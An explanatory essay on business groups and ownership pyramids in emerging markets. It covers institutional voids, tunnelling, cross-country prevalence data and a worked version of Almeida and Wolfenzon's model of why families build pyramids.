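# Business groups as responses to institutional voids in emerging markets

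## What are business groups, pyramids and institutional voids?

A business group is a set of legally separate companies that act together under common control. The controller is usually a family, and its companies may be as unrelated as a cement maker, an insurer and a hotel chain. Samsung in South Korea and Tata in India are examples. Koreans call a large family group a *chaebol*, Latin Americans speak of a *grupo económico*, and Indians of a business house. *Business Groups Reconsidered* (Carney, Van Essen and colleagues, 2017) reports that groups account for more than half of national output in some emerging markets (economies whose markets and legal systems are still developing).

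*Business Groups in Emerging Markets* (Khanna and Yafeh, 2007), a survey that is the usual starting point for the subject, describes business groups as legally independent firms held together by lasting ties. Some ties are formal, such as one company owning shares in another, and some are informal, such as family relationships between directors. Each company has its own board, debts and, often, outside shareholders, but the companies are under common control, which means that one person or family can coordinate what they all do. A company that belongs to no group is called a stand-alone firm.

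### Conglomerates and keiretsu

A business group differs from a conglomerate, which also spans unrelated industries but is one company with divisions and a single set of shareholders. An investor who wants to own only a conglomerate's steel division has to buy shares in the whole company, including its hotels. In a group, the steel maker and the hotel chain can each sell shares to the public, and the family can own 60% of one and 15% of the other. A headquarters runs a conglomerate's divisions through a single chain of command, whereas coordination in a group depends on what Carney and colleagues describe as a network of kinship, commercial and financial links.

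Because of this legal difference, a controlling family can let one company in a group go bankrupt without paying its debts, which Khanna and Yafeh list among the possible reasons why families like the form. The family also has a different financial interest in each company, and most of the problems described below arise from this. The United States had diversified groups until the mid-1930s, when President Roosevelt's tax policies pushed their owners to merge the companies into conglomerates or sell them.

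Japan's keiretsu are harder to classify. Before the Second World War, families controlled large Japanese groups called zaibatsu. The American occupation broke these up after 1945, and many of the companies regrouped as keiretsu in the early 1950s. A keiretsu of this kind has a bank at its centre and no controlling family. The member companies own small stakes in one another, and the heads of the core members meet in a Presidents' Club. The members cooperate, but no one has the power to order one company to rescue another. Keiretsu count as business groups if any lasting tie between firms is enough, but most do not if the definition requires common control.

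### The arithmetic of a pyramid

Many families hold their companies in a pyramid, a chain of ownership in which a controlled company controls further companies. In the standard example, a family owns 50% of company A (strictly, it would want one share more than half), and A owns 50% of company B on the same basis. Small investors, each with too few votes to matter, own the rest of both. The family picks A's directors, who vote A's shares in B, so the family picks B's directors too. If B earns 100 and pays it all out, A receives 50 and the family's share of that is 25, so the family controls B with a claim on only 25% of its profits.

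Now let B own 50% of a third company, C. The family still decides what C does, but when C pays out 100, B gets 50, A gets 25 and the family gets 12.50.

*Control rights* are the power to decide what a company does, usually through votes. *Cash-flow rights* are the share of its profits that an owner can claim. Cash-flow rights are found by multiplying the stakes along the chain, so three links of 50% give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. Where several chains lead to the same company, one adds the results, as Masulis, Pham and Zein do in *Family Business Groups around the World*. A common convention measures control rights by the smallest voting stake in the chain, which is 50% in this example.

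The *wedge* is the gap between the family's voting rights and its cash-flow rights. It is zero at A, 25 percentage points at B and 37.5 points at C. If the family also bought 10% of C directly, its votes there would rise to 60% and its cash-flow rights to 22.5%, leaving the wedge unchanged. Adding more 50% links to the chain would widen it. A shareholder can often control a company with much less than half the votes, and Masulis and colleagues treat 20% as enough when nobody holds more. With three links of 20%, the family would control C with a claim on 0.8% of its profits. The wedge would be smaller, at 19.2 percentage points, because the family would also have fewer votes. But its voting stake would be 25 times its share of the profits, compared with four times for links of 50%.

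A family can also create a wedge without a pyramid, by giving its own shares extra votes (dual-class shares) or by having group companies hold shares in each other (cross-shareholding). Many groups are not pyramids. In a horizontal group, the family owns its stake in every company directly, so with ordinary shares it has no wedge in any of them.

### Diversion, tunnelling and institutional voids

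The wedge matters because it lets the family gain from a deal that harms a company it controls. Suppose the family owns a plot of land and has C buy it for 100 more than it is worth. The family gains 100 and C loses 100, but only 12.50 of C's loss falls on the family, which comes out 87.50 ahead. This is called *diversion*, which means that a controller takes value from a company and does not share it with the other owners. An inflated salary for a nephew is another example.

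*Tunnelling* is diversion that moves value between group companies at the expense of minority shareholders, the outside owners who do not control the company. Suppose C sells parts to A for 100 less than the market price, so A gains 100 and C loses 100. Through its stakes along the chain, the family makes a net gain of 37.50, and A's outside shareholders gain the same amount. B's outside shareholders lose 25 and C's lose 50. The value stays within the group, and C's accounts need only show a sale to a regular customer.

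The word "tunneling" dates from studies of how controlling owners in the Czech Republic stripped minority shareholders of their assets. Khanna and Yafeh report a subtler Korean version, in which one chaebol company takes over a struggling company in the same group. The buyer's minority shareholders tend to lose, while the controlling family gains through its stakes elsewhere in the group. They add that some such takeovers may be honest mutual insurance, and the two can look the same from outside.

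The defence of business groups against the charge that they take other people's money starts from the *institutional void*, a missing or weak market-supporting institution. Markets for capital and labour depend on auditors whom lenders can trust, courts that enforce contracts within a reasonable time, credit-rating agencies, technical colleges and recruitment firms. Where one of these is missing, somebody who wants to build a factory has to do without it or supply a replacement. Hyundai needed trained technicians, so it set up a training centre for the whole group, along with an applied research institute. A small stand-alone firm could hardly have afforded either. The same argument applies to capital and trust.

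### How common groups are

Khanna and Yafeh assembled firm-level data from between 1988 and 1997 for twelve emerging markets, using domestic sources to classify the firms. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The last column shows the total assets of the median group company divided by those of the median unaffiliated company.

| Country | Firms in sample | Group firms | Share | Relative size of group firms |
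|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 236 | 153 | 65% | 2.8 |
| Thailand | 415 | 258 | 62% | 2.3 |
| Turkey | 40 | 21 | 53% | 1.0 |
| South Korea | 427 | 218 | 51% | 3.9 |
| Brazil | 108 | 51 | 47% | 2.5 |
| Taiwan | 178 | 79 | 44% | 2.0 |
| Argentina | 25 | 11 | 44% | 5.5 |
| Mexico | 55 | 19 | 35% | 2.3 |
| India | 5,446 | 1,821 | 33% | 4.4 |
| Philippines | 148 | 37 | 25% | 3.4 |
| Israel | 183 | 43 | 23% | 5.0 |
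| Chile | 225 | 50 | 22% | 18.7 |

The share of sampled firms that belong to business groups ranges from about a fifth in Chile to about two thirds in Indonesia. Chile's low figure understates the groups' importance, since the median group company there was almost nineteen times the size of the median unaffiliated firm. Some of the samples are also very small.

The counts depend heavily on how group membership is defined. Khanna and Yafeh (2005), in the draft version of *Business Groups in Emerging Markets*, called these figures indicative and cited Japan as a cautionary example. If only members of the Presidents' Clubs count, under 10% of Japanese firms belong to groups. A directory that uses a broader definition puts the share of listed firms between a third and a half. Legal definitions do not resolve this, because they differ across countries and some countries, including China, have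 no clear definition of a company group.

Masulis and colleagues later made a much larger count, using ownership data mostly from 2002. They traced the ultimate owners of 28,635 listed companies in 45 countries and recorded a family group wherever one family controlled at least two listed companies in the same market. In the average country, 19% of listed companies belonged to such a group. The share reached 67% in Sri Lanka. It was only 11% in Singapore, but those companies made up 41% of the stock market's value. In Chile it was at least 40%, about double the share in the older table. Chilean groups are unlikely to have doubled their share in about six years, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of firms and the definition of group membership.

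In 2005 Khanna and Yafeh wrote that nobody really knew how many business groups were pyramids, and two years later they could offer only scattered national estimates. Groups can be hard to classify. Samsung, for example, combines vertical chains with cross-shareholdings. The best available estimate, from Masulis and colleagues, is that about two thirds of family groups are pyramids. The share varies widely by country. Every family group in Colombia and Sri Lanka was a pyramid, while about 60% of those in India and Pakistan were horizontal. The estimate depends on a blunt rule that counts a whole group as a pyramid if it holds even one listed company through another listed company. A chain that runs only through unlisted companies does not count.

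More recent figures measure something slightly different, the share of large listed companies that are subsidiaries of another company. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, examined the fifty largest listed companies in each of several markets as of the end of 2019. Its *Corporate ownership and concentration* (2022) puts the share at 58% in Indonesia, 56% in Chile and only 12% in South Korea. The South Korean figure seems low, because *The Corporate Governance of Business Groups Around the World* (Aguilera, Federo and colleagues, 2024) reports that groups control more than half the value of the country's listed companies. A likely reason is that the OECD counted only stakes above 25%, and much chaebol control runs through smaller ones.

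The OECD's *Global public markets and corporate ownership* shows that at the end of 2024, private companies owned 50% of the stock market in Chile, 49% in Indonesia and 29% in India, compared with 9% worldwide and 3% in the United States. This is a proxy for how common business groups are, since a company can own shares in another without controlling it. But the figures don't suggest that business groups are disappearing from the countries where early surveys found them.

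### Paragons or parasites?

It is puzzling that families build structures with a wide wedge and that outside investors buy the shares. In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership and Dual Class Equity*, the legal scholars Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) argued that such structures could create agency costs, the losses that arise when the person who decides is not the person who pays, ten times as large as those under an ordinary majority owner. Outside investors can see this danger, and if they protect themselves by paying less, the family receives less whenever it sells shares. Yet the groups do not clearly perform badly. In Khanna and Yafeh's data, the median group company in Brazil, Israel and the Philippines had a higher return on assets and steadier profits than the median unaffiliated company, though not all of these differences are statistically significant.

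Khanna and Yafeh framed the dispute as whether business groups are "paragons or parasites". On the first view, a group is an efficient answer to institutional voids, and it should lose its advantage and gradually break up as courts, banks and stock markets improve. On the second, a group is an opaque device for extracting money from shareholders, workers and the state, and its owners will use their wealth and political connections to preserve the conditions that made them rich. The two views can be hard to tell apart at a single point in time, because both predict many groups in countries with weak institutions. They differ on whether weak institutions produced the groups or resulted from them. Khanna and Yafeh thought the answer varied by country, by group and perhaps by period. Carney and colleagues called the choice too coarse, since some groups neither fade away nor live off their home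 market, but become companies that compete abroad.

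## Why would a group take the place of a missing market?

The view of groups as paragons draws on an older explanation of why firms exist. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why people organise into firms if prices direct resources so well that they could buy everything they need from one another. He answered that there is a "cost to using the price mechanism". A buyer has to find a supplier, agree terms, inspect the goods and perhaps go to court over them. Oliver Williamson later developed this into a general theory of transaction costs, in which people organise an activity inside a firm when that costs less than buying it from outside.

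Suppose a factory can buy a part for 100 or make it less efficiently for 120. If finding a supplier and enforcing the contract costs 10, the factory should buy the part. If that costs 40, it should make the part itself. Langlois (2009), in *Economic Institutions and the Boundaries of the Firm*, observes that Coase's followers mostly took courts, property rights and a good supply of trading partners for granted. In a country without them, a cost of 40 may be normal.

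### From Leff to Khanna and Palepu

Leff (1978), in *Industrial Organization and Entrepreneurship in the Developing Countries*, described the group as a way of coping with defective markets for capital, labour, risk, and the goods that one factory sells to another. After the Second World War, many development economists expected poor countries to stagnate for lack of entrepreneurs, yet manufacturing output in developing countries grew by 7.5% a year between 1960 and 1973. Leff (1979), in *Entrepreneurship and Economic Development*, credited groups with part of this growth. They pooled money from rich people who knew each other, often through their own banks, and spread it over many lines of business. Working in many industries also gave the owners better information about where to invest. A group could therefore do much of an entrepreneur's work without an unusually daring person in charge.

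Leff had a narrower class of groups in mind than later writers. Langlois notes that Leff's definition excludes family-owned pyramids, but thinks the argument applies to them even more strongly. That seems right about filling gaps in markets, but not about incentives. Leff saw an advantage in groups not separating ownership from control, because the people in charge then bear the losses from their own mistakes. A family that controls a company through a pyramid, with a claim on 12.5% of its profits, bears very little of those losses.

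In a 1997 article for managers, Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu of Harvard Business School introduced the terms now used to defend business groups. Western strategists at the time favoured companies that concentrated on one business. Khanna and Palepu replied that this advice assumed institutions that many emerging markets lacked, and they described the gaps in five areas: capital, labour, products, contracts and government. Research on Indian groups, such as *When the Fog Subsides* (2025), still starts from their premise.

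### What is missing, and what the group does instead

Lending to a stranger makes sense only if somebody can check what the stranger does with the money. India before 1991 had banks and a stock market but very little checking. *Emerging Market Business Groups, Foreign Intermediaries, and Corporate Governance* (Khanna and Palepu, 2000) describes state-run banks whose task was to lend as much as possible to industry, and which were often instructed to side with managers in any dispute. An official committee admitted in 1991 that nobody had monitored the loans for decades. Takeovers could not discipline bad managers either, because half to two thirds of a typical company's shares never changed hands. Checking was even harder in Russia, where only 100 of 5,000 privatised enterprises published financial statements, and a typical balance sheet listed everything the company owned in three lines.

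A family that controls both a cement maker and a new chemicals company can see for itself whether the chemicals company is sound, and can finance it from the cement maker's surplus. A stand-alone start-up has no such surplus and no convincing way to prove its worth to outsiders. India does not fit this explanation perfectly, though. Before 1991, an entrepreneur with a government permit could more or less count on support from a state lender, so India lacked scrutiny more than money. Groups also made outside scrutiny harder, because their controllers could move funds between companies with little disclosure.

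The market for skilled labour may lack technical colleges, credentials that employers trust, and recruitment firms. A large group can run its own training centre, such as Hyundai's, because it spreads the cost over many companies. Suppose a centre costs 10 million a year to run and saves each company that uses it 1 million. A single company would lose 9 million a year, while a group of twenty would gain 10 million. A stand-alone firm also risks training a welder who then leaves for a competitor, whereas a group can offer the welder the next job at another of its companies. Khanna and Yafeh, who also cite Tata as an example, say that Leff's early work stressed labour more than capital, and that later researchers neglected labour mostly because data on capital were easier to find.

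Bhattacharyya and Rahman (2003), in *Why large local conglomerates may not work in emerging markets*, grant that a group can in principle run a training centre and transfer surplus staff between companies instead of dismissing them. But they argue that many such gains never appear because top managers struggle to run such a sprawling group.

Customers face a similar problem to lenders. Without consumer testing or courts that enforce guarantees, they cannot easily tell good cement from bad, and a new company may need years to earn their trust. A group can let a new company use its name from the first day. Both customers and investors have relied on Tata's reputation for quality and honesty. In the mid-1990s, the trading house Jardine Matheson wanted a stake in India's growth, so it put a large sum into Tata Industries and left Tata considerable discretion over how to use it.

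Where courts are slow, a company can also avoid relying on them by trading with companies under the same control. If one delivers late, the controlling family can settle the matter. Leff, Behr, Frieden and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Envy*, add that members of a group often share an ethnic or communal background, which makes it easier to get information and to notice when somebody breaks a promise. This exclusiveness also causes resentment among people outside the group.

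Sometimes a company has no suitable supplier to contract with. Koo Cha-Kyung, a former chairman of the South Korean group LG, recalled that he and his father began with face cream in the late 1940s. No company in the country could supply good enough plastic caps for the jars, so they started a plastics business. Caps alone could not keep the plant running, so it also made combs and toothbrushes, and later fan blades and telephone cases, which led the family into electronics. Plastics also led to oil refining, and the refinery came to pay insurance premiums worth more than half the revenue of the country's largest insurer, so the family started an insurance company. The missing-market explanation fits the caps very well but the insurance company less well, since South Korea already had an insurer and the family may simply have wanted to keep the premiums.

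A group can also handle its companies' dealings with government. Under India's permit system, known as the Licence Raj, prominent businesses kept offices in the capital that people called "industrial embassies". One such office can serve thirty companies, while a small firm could not afford its own. The office may help honest companies comply with unreasonably complicated rules. But critics attacked the same dealings, accusing some businesses of using their political influence to keep finance from rivals. Khanna and Palepu themselves list economies of scale in lobbying among the reasons groups are hard to discipline.

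### Why it helps to be in many industries

Training centres and lobbying offices explain only why a group should be big, while reputation also explains why it should be diversified.

Suppose that customers who catch a company cheating stop buying from it, and that their continued trust is worth 100 to the company. If selling adulterated cement would bring in 150, a stand-alone cement maker will do it. Now suppose the cement maker belongs to a group of ten companies that trade under one name, each with trust worth 100, and that customers who catch one cheating would stop buying from all ten. Selling adulterated cement would still bring in 150 but would cost the group 1,000, so the group's owners sell unadulterated cement.

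But a family that is willing to lose its name may as well cheat in every business at once. If all ten companies could gain 150 each by cheating, the family would gain 1,500 and lose trust worth 1,000, so the group would be no more trustworthy than the stand-alone firm. The shared name protects customers only if the total gain from cheating is smaller than the total value of trust across the group. A hotel chain and a tea company with little to gain from cheating can in effect vouch for a cement maker with a lot to gain, but ten cement makers cannot do this for one another. Customers must also know which companies belong to the group and be ready to punish the tea company for bad cement.

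A group that spans many industries can also solve a coordination problem. A steel mill may be profitable only if there is a railway to carry the steel, and the railway may be profitable only if there is steel to carry. Development economists once hoped that governments would plan a "big push" in many industries at once. In *Finance and Governance in Developing Economies*, Morck (2011) argues that such planning suffers from the usual failures of government, and that a large group may succeed instead because its controlling shareholder profits from building both the mill and the railway.

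### What the defence predicts

If groups earn their keep by filling voids, several things should follow:

1. Belonging to a group should be worth more in countries, regions and industries where the voids are deeper.
2. The benefit should shrink as markets develop, and groups that offer nothing else should narrow their range or break up.
3. Large, diverse groups should gain more than small ones, because they can spread the cost of a training centre and have more reputation to lose.
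4. Money and staff should move to the companies that can make best use of them, and not simply to those in which the family owns the most.

Some evidence fits the prediction about deeper voids. Fisman and Khanna, whose work Khanna and Yafeh summarise, found that Indian group companies were more likely than stand-alone or state-owned firms to set up in poor, underdeveloped parts of the country, possibly because a group can supply some of the infrastructure itself. But those areas may also be the most corrupt, where political connections are most useful. A historical case provides stronger evidence. British merchant houses of the early twentieth century built pyramidal groups overseas but not in Britain, although they raised money from British investors, who treated membership of such a group as a mark of quality.

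It is unclear whether groups should decline as markets develop. In a survey of groups in Chile and India, Khanna and Palepu found that group activity increased after far-reaching market reforms, apparently with higher profits, and that the gains probably came more from products and labour than from capital. One explanation, from Manikandan and Ramachandran's *Beyond institutional voids* (2013), is that reforms open up new industries, and a group made of many separate companies is good at spotting and seizing these opportunities. Their data on Indian firms from 1994 to 2010 support this. *Business groups in developing capital markets* (2014) argues that groups and capital markets need not be substitutes, even if poor capital markets gave rise to the groups.

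This may all be true, but it makes the defence hard to refute. If a shrinking group is evidence that markets have improved, and a growing group is evidence that reform has created new gaps, then neither outcome can count against the theory. To test it fairly, researchers have to name in advance the void that a reform closes, then check whether the benefit that depends on that void falls.

### Is "void" a circular idea?

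If the only evidence of an institutional void is that a group has filled it, the theory is true by definition. Critics, including Bothello, Nason and Schnyder in a 2019 article, have also objected that the term "void" treats the markets of Britain and the United States as the norm and whatever other countries have as an absence. In *Studying Developing Country Business Groups*, Mazumdar complains that some premises about groups are accepted without question, and urges researchers to investigate how particular groups work and change over time.

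Defenders can answer the charge of circularity by measuring voids without looking at groups. The World Bank published figures on how efficiently each country's courts enforced contracts and how long bankruptcy took. Khanna and Yafeh compared these with the performance of group companies and found no clear pattern. Group companies seemed to do well both in Israel, where contract enforcement was relatively efficient, and in the Philippines, where it was poor. Their profits were steady but low in both South Korea, which ranked relatively high on enforcement, and Argentina, which ranked relatively low. This first independent check was not encouraging, but it was also crude, since it compared twelve countries that differ in many other ways. Masulis and colleagues studied 45 countries and found that family groups, especially pyramids, were more common where capital was scarce. The defence predicts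 this, but the same pattern would appear if powerful groups kept capital scarce for everyone else.

The complaint about Anglo-American norms has some force against the usual definition of voids. Khanna and Palepu (2005), in *The Evolution of Concentrated Ownership in India*, define them as the absence of specialised intermediaries, but a country may lack an intermediary because it doesn't need one. Langlois gives the example of American wheat, which needed no official grades before the railways. It travelled in sacks, and buyers knew which farmer had filled each one, so the farmer's reputation guaranteed the quality. Then the railways made it economical to store wheat in bulk. Grain elevators mixed everyone's crop together, and the Chicago exchange had to pay for standard grades, which it backed with inspection.

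It is better to define a void by the job that nobody is doing. One can ask how much it costs a lender to find out whether a borrower repays debts, either from a credit agency or from a merchant community in which everyone knows everyone. This is closer to Coase's recommendation to compare real arrangements with each other rather than with an ideal.

### Favours, market power, taxes and sons

Groups may exist for reasons that have little to do with voids. Many grew with substantial support from the state. The Japanese zaibatsu grew out of a privatisation programme in the early 1880s and expanded through generous government contracts. General Park's government in South Korea controlled credit and foreign currency, and gave the chaebol preferential access to both.

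Khanna and Palepu use turnover among the largest Indian groups to argue that political favours did not keep them on top. They reason that favours would have kept the same groups there for decades. Of the fifty largest groups in 1969, 32 had not been in the top fifty in 1939, and 43 of the fifty largest in the late 1990s had not been there in 1969. Among the largest American firms, the corresponding numbers of newcomers were 28 and 37. Part of the earlier Indian turnover occurred because British assets passed to Indian owners when British rule ended, but this does not explain the later, larger turnover. The figures are good evidence against permanent entrenchment but weaker evidence against favours, because a government can change its favourites. Khanna and Palepu themselves attribute the rise of the Ambani group to its skill at using the licensing system to its advantage.

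Market power is another possible explanation for groups, and Leff conceded much of this. He wrote that groups turn flaws in the markets for inputs into flaws in the markets for products. A steel monopolist normally has to bargain with powerful suppliers and customers, which limits what it can charge. In Leff's sketch of an economy with *i* supplying and *j* buying industries, this restraint depends on (*i* − 1)(*j* − 1) for a firm in one industry and on (*i* − *k*)(*j* − *k*) for a group in *k* industries. With ten of each, the figure is 81 for the single firm and 25 for a group in five industries. Khanna and Yafeh found surprisingly little empirical work on the question, and one study of French groups found hardly any market power.

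Taxes explain some odd features of business groups that institutional voids do not. In India in the 1980s, manufacturers sheltered income from harsh taxes by investing in unrelated businesses, so several companies in one group might each own a cement plant. Missing markets alone would give a group little reason to own more than one cement business.

Family also affects how groups are structured. In a study of 70 Thai groups, Bertrand and colleagues found that a group's structure was related to how many sons and brothers the founder had. The number of sons a founder has doesn't depend on how well the courts work, so at least part of a group's structure must come from the need to divide an inheritance.

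### What happens when favours lose their value?

These explanations are hard to separate because large groups tend to have a bank, a training centre, friends in government and a patriarch all at once. To test them against each other, Ghemawat and Khanna (1998), in *The Nature of Diversified Business Groups*, studied how two of India's largest groups responded to the reforms that began in 1991, which exposed companies to much more competition. A group that depends on government favours should shrink after such a shock, but a group that makes up for weak financial markets need not, as long as those markets remain weak.

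They worked out the prediction about favours in a small model. A group and a rival both spend money to persuade an official to grant them a licence worth *V*. The group has better access, so each rupee it spends counts *R* times as much as a rupee from the rival. If the group spends *x* and the rival spends *y*, the group wins with probability *Rx*/(*Rx* + *y*). Access is scarce, however, and a group that enters *n* markets has only *R*/*n* of it in each. When both sides spend the amounts that suit them best, the group's expected profit is

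*nV*(*R*/(*n* + *R*))²

which is largest when *n* = *R*. A group with an *R* of 6 should therefore be in six markets, and if reform halves the value of its access it should retreat to three. Competition has a similar effect. With *R* still at 6, a second rival in every market cuts the best number from six to just under three.

The two groups retreated only in part. RPG moved aggressively into telecommunications and power, and Ballarpur tried to enter infrastructure. According to Khanna and Yafeh, Ghemawat and Khanna regard such profitable expansion, despite hostile changes in regulation, as evidence that groups do not exist only to win favours. Two groups are too few to show how such reforms affect groups in general, and researchers disagree about whether unrelated businesses are still worth combining afterwards. *Are there limits to diversification in emerging economies*, in the Journal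 of Management Studies, attributes the disagreement to a failure to distinguish a single company's strategy from that of its whole group.

The industries the two groups entered also weaken the test. As Ghemawat and Khanna acknowledge, companies still had to bid for licences in several of the new markets, and RPG's new industries included telecommunications and power. Political access may have remained as valuable there as before, or become more so. The test is therefore evidence against the idea that groups depend wholly on the old permit system, but it provides little evidence of how much they depend on political connections.

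Software is a cleaner case because the Licence Raj barely touched it. Khanna and Palepu found that business groups were still prominent in the Indian software industry, and that they did not keep new entrepreneurs out. Government favours do not easily explain the groups' prominence, since there were few available. Voids in the markets for capital and skilled labour do not easily explain it either, because Khanna and Palepu chose software as the industry where a group's own supply of money and talent should matter least.

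## Why build a pyramid, and does the defence need a large wedge?

Filling voids may explain why a family controls many companies, but it does not explain why the family owns them through one another rather than holding a stake in each directly, as families in horizontal groups do. The traditional explanation, which Berle and Means gave for American pyramids in 1932, is that a chain of companies lets a family control a lot of capital with little money of its own. If that is the whole explanation, the defence of business groups is weak, because families would be building pyramids to create the same wedge that gives them a reason to divert money.

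Almeida and Wolfenzon (2005) proposed another explanation in *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups*. In their model, a family builds a pyramid to use cash that one of its companies already holds, and any wedge is a side effect.

### Where the money for a new company comes from

A family controls company A and owns a fraction *a* of its shares. The company has cash of *c*. The family can now set up company B, which costs *i* and will earn *r*. Investor protection is poor, so the family can divert a fraction *d* of what B earns. Outside investors know this, so they will pay at most (1 − *d*)*r* for all of B's shares, the part the family cannot take. To keep things simple, the interest rate is zero and diversion wastes nothing. The family can sell shares without votes, so it controls B however few of B's shares it owns.

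The family can pay for B in two ways. Under direct ownership, A pays out its cash as a dividend, and the family puts its share of the dividend into B. The most it can raise is

*ac* + (1 − *d*)*r*

In a pyramid, A pays no dividend and sets up B itself. All of A's cash is then available, including the part that would have gone to minority shareholders, and the most the family can raise is

*c* + (1 − *d*)*r*

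Suppose the family owns half of A, which has 40 in cash. B costs 100 and will earn 130, of which the family can divert 40%. Outsiders will therefore pay at most 78 for B. Under direct ownership, the family can raise 20 + 78 = 98, which is 2 less than B costs. Through a pyramid, the family can raise up to 40 + 78 = 118, so it can build B.

A puts in its 40 and raises another 60 by selling outsiders 60/78 of B's shares, or about 77%. It keeps the remaining 23%. Since the family owns half of A, its cash-flow stake in B is only about 11.5%.

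### Who gains and who loses

When B earns its 130, the family diverts 52 and leaves 78 for the shareholders. B's outside investors receive 60, which is what they paid. A receives the other 18, split equally between the family and A's minority shareholders. The family ends up with 61 and the minority shareholders with 9. If A had paid out its cash instead, each side would have had 20.

The project creates 30 of new value, so it is efficient. But the family gains 41, and 11 of that comes from A's minority shareholders. The group could be called a paragon or a parasite, depending on whether one considers only the total gain or only the minority shareholders' loss.

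In general, the family ends up with *ac* + (*r* − *i*) under direct ownership, if it can raise the money. In a pyramid it ends up with

*ac* + (*r* − *i*) − (1 − *a*)[(1 − *d*)*r* − *i*]

The expression in square brackets is what B returns to its shareholders after diversion, minus what B cost. Here it is 78 − 100 = −22. A's minority shareholders bear half of that loss, so the family is 11 better off with a pyramid than under direct ownership, even if it could borrow the missing 2.

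The sign of the bracket determines which structure the family prefers. If the family could divert only 20%, outsiders would pay up to 104 for B, and the bracket would be +4. The family would then own B directly and end up with 50. It would get only 48 in a pyramid, because it would have to share a good investment with A's other shareholders. Higher revenue or a lower cost has the same effect as better investor protection. With diversion back at 40%, the family would prefer direct ownership if B earned 170 or cost only 75. In this model, families directly own the companies that are most rewarding for shareholders and put the least rewarding ones into pyramids.

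But the project did not require the minority shareholders to lose. If the family had to pay them 11 in compensation, it would still end up with 50, which is 30 more than it would have had from a dividend. If the family owned all of A, it could finance B the same way without harming any minority shareholders. B is possible because one owner controls A's cash and can commit all of it. However, courts strong enough to enforce the compensation could probably also stop the family from diverting so much from B, and then the family might not need a pyramid.

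### A better owner without money

Suppose that an entrepreneur could run B better than the family and earn 156 from it instead of 130. The entrepreneur has no wealth and would be just as tempted to divert 40%. Outsiders would therefore pay at most 60% of 156, or 93.6, for a company that costs 100 to build. The entrepreneur cannot raise the money, so the family builds B and it earns 130.

If better investor protection limits diversion to 30%, the entrepreneur can offer outsiders 109.2 and enters the market. The table below shows how much each party could raise at different levels of diversion when B costs 100.

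| Share an owner can divert | Family, directly | Family, through A | Entrepreneur | Who builds B | Value created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72 | 92 | 62.4 | Nobody | 0 |
| 40% | 98 | 118 | 93.6 | Family, through A | 30 |
| 30% | 111 | 131 | 109.2 | Entrepreneur | 56 |
| 20% | 124 | 144 | 124.8 | Entrepreneur | 56 |

With these numbers, the pyramid is useful only when investor protection is fairly weak. If protection is weaker still, even the family cannot raise enough from outsiders to supplement A's cash. If protection is stronger, the family's cash is no longer an advantage. This is a precise version of the claim that groups fill voids, and it predicts that a group will lose new projects to better-run rivals as the void closes.

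Almeida and Wolfenzon also conclude that, among the groups that arise in their model, a pyramid is a sign that somebody else may have been able to run the new company better. In the model, a family prefers to own B directly only when outsiders would pay more than B costs. But a more productive entrepreneur could then raise the money too, and would take the project. A group whose only advantage is its money will therefore always be a pyramid, and a horizontal group can arise only where the family is also the better manager.

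Whether this counts against the group depends on the alternative. At 40% diversion, the alternative to a family that creates 30 is an empty site. The entrepreneur's extra 26 is a good reason to improve investor protection, but banning pyramids without improving it would only lose the 30.

The contest between the family and the entrepreneur is the least realistic part of the model. The entrepreneur always wins if outsiders will supply the money, even though the family can still raise more at 30% diversion. Almeida and Wolfenzon admit this is "a bit extreme", because a rich family might drive out a barely viable rival, for instance by cutting prices. The model could also overstate the loss when the family wins, because it does not let the family hire the entrepreneur to manage B, which might capture some of the extra 26 without any reform.

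### Why would anyone buy shares in company A?

Investors may buy A's shares even if they expect to lose money when the family builds a pyramid, partly because the share price already reflects that loss. Investors who foresee B will pay 9 for the half of A that gives them a claim on 20 of its cash, so they break even. The family bears the loss instead, because it receives less when it first sells the shares.

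Almeida and Wolfenzon show that the family may have good reason to keep the option of building a pyramid, even though ruling it out would get a better price for A's shares. Suppose A costs 20 to set up and will earn either 50 or 20, with equal probability, and the family starts with no money. If the family rules out pyramids, it can raise the 20 by selling four sevenths of A, since A earns 35 on average. If A then earns 50, the family's share is about 21.4. Together with the 78 that outsiders would pay for B, it has about 99.4, just short of the 100 that B costs, so it never builds B.

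Now suppose the family makes no such promise. Investors demand five sixths of A for their 20, because they expect to lose on B if A does well. The family builds B if A earns 50 but cannot if A earns 20, because 20 + 78 is again too little. The investors receive about 23.3 in the good case and 16.7 in the bad one, so on average they get back the 20 they paid. The family expects to end up with 30 instead of 15.

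This example also implies that pyramids should grow after an existing company has done well, and there is some evidence that they do. Almeida and Wolfenzon cite a history of the Pesenti group in Italy, which the family enlarged by adding subsidiaries to companies it already owned. They also cite research on East Asia that found companies with a wide wedge tend to be younger than those with a narrow one.

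The argument relies on investors foreseeing the pyramid. The Pesenti family's first company, Italcementi, dates from 1865, but the family did not begin buying the companies that became its pyramid until 1945. Almeida and Wolfenzon concede that the shareholders of 1865 probably did not foresee this. Shareholders who do not foresee a pyramid pay too much for their shares and lose money as a result.

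### Pyramids and dual-class shares

A family that only wanted votes without a matching share of the profits would not need a chain of companies. It could own B directly, keep shares that carry all the votes and sell the rest to the public. In the worked example, this dual-class structure could give the family the same 11.5% claim on B's profits, but it would not raise enough to pay for B. Even if the family sold all the rights to B's profits, it would have only its own 20 and the outsiders' 78, with no money from A.

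This is the main difference between the model and the traditional explanation, which cannot account for why a family that is free to issue non-voting shares would build a pyramid. Families do seem to prefer pyramids. Masulis and colleagues found dual-class shares in only 15% of family groups and cross-shareholdings in 10%.

Italian data allow a more direct comparison. Bianchi, Bianco and Enriques, whose figures Almeida and Wolfenzon report, calculated how much capital a family controlled for each unit of its own. The ratio is 2 for a family that directly owns half of a company with only ordinary shares. Italian law allowed companies to issue half their capital as non-voting shares, which could raise the ratio to 4. The De Benedetti group reached 10.33 and the Agnelli group 8.86, more than dual-class shares alone could have given them. But the ratio was only 3.66 for the Berlusconi group and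 1.95 for Pirelli. These two families could have reached those ratios without a pyramid, so they probably had another reason for building one.

### How large does the wedge have to be?

The family's stake in B was small because A had so little cash. Suppose A had 90 instead of 40. It would need only 10 from outsiders and would sell them about 13% of B. The family's cash-flow stake in B would then be about 44%, not far below its 50% stake in A. If A had 100 or more, the family's stake in B would also be 50%.

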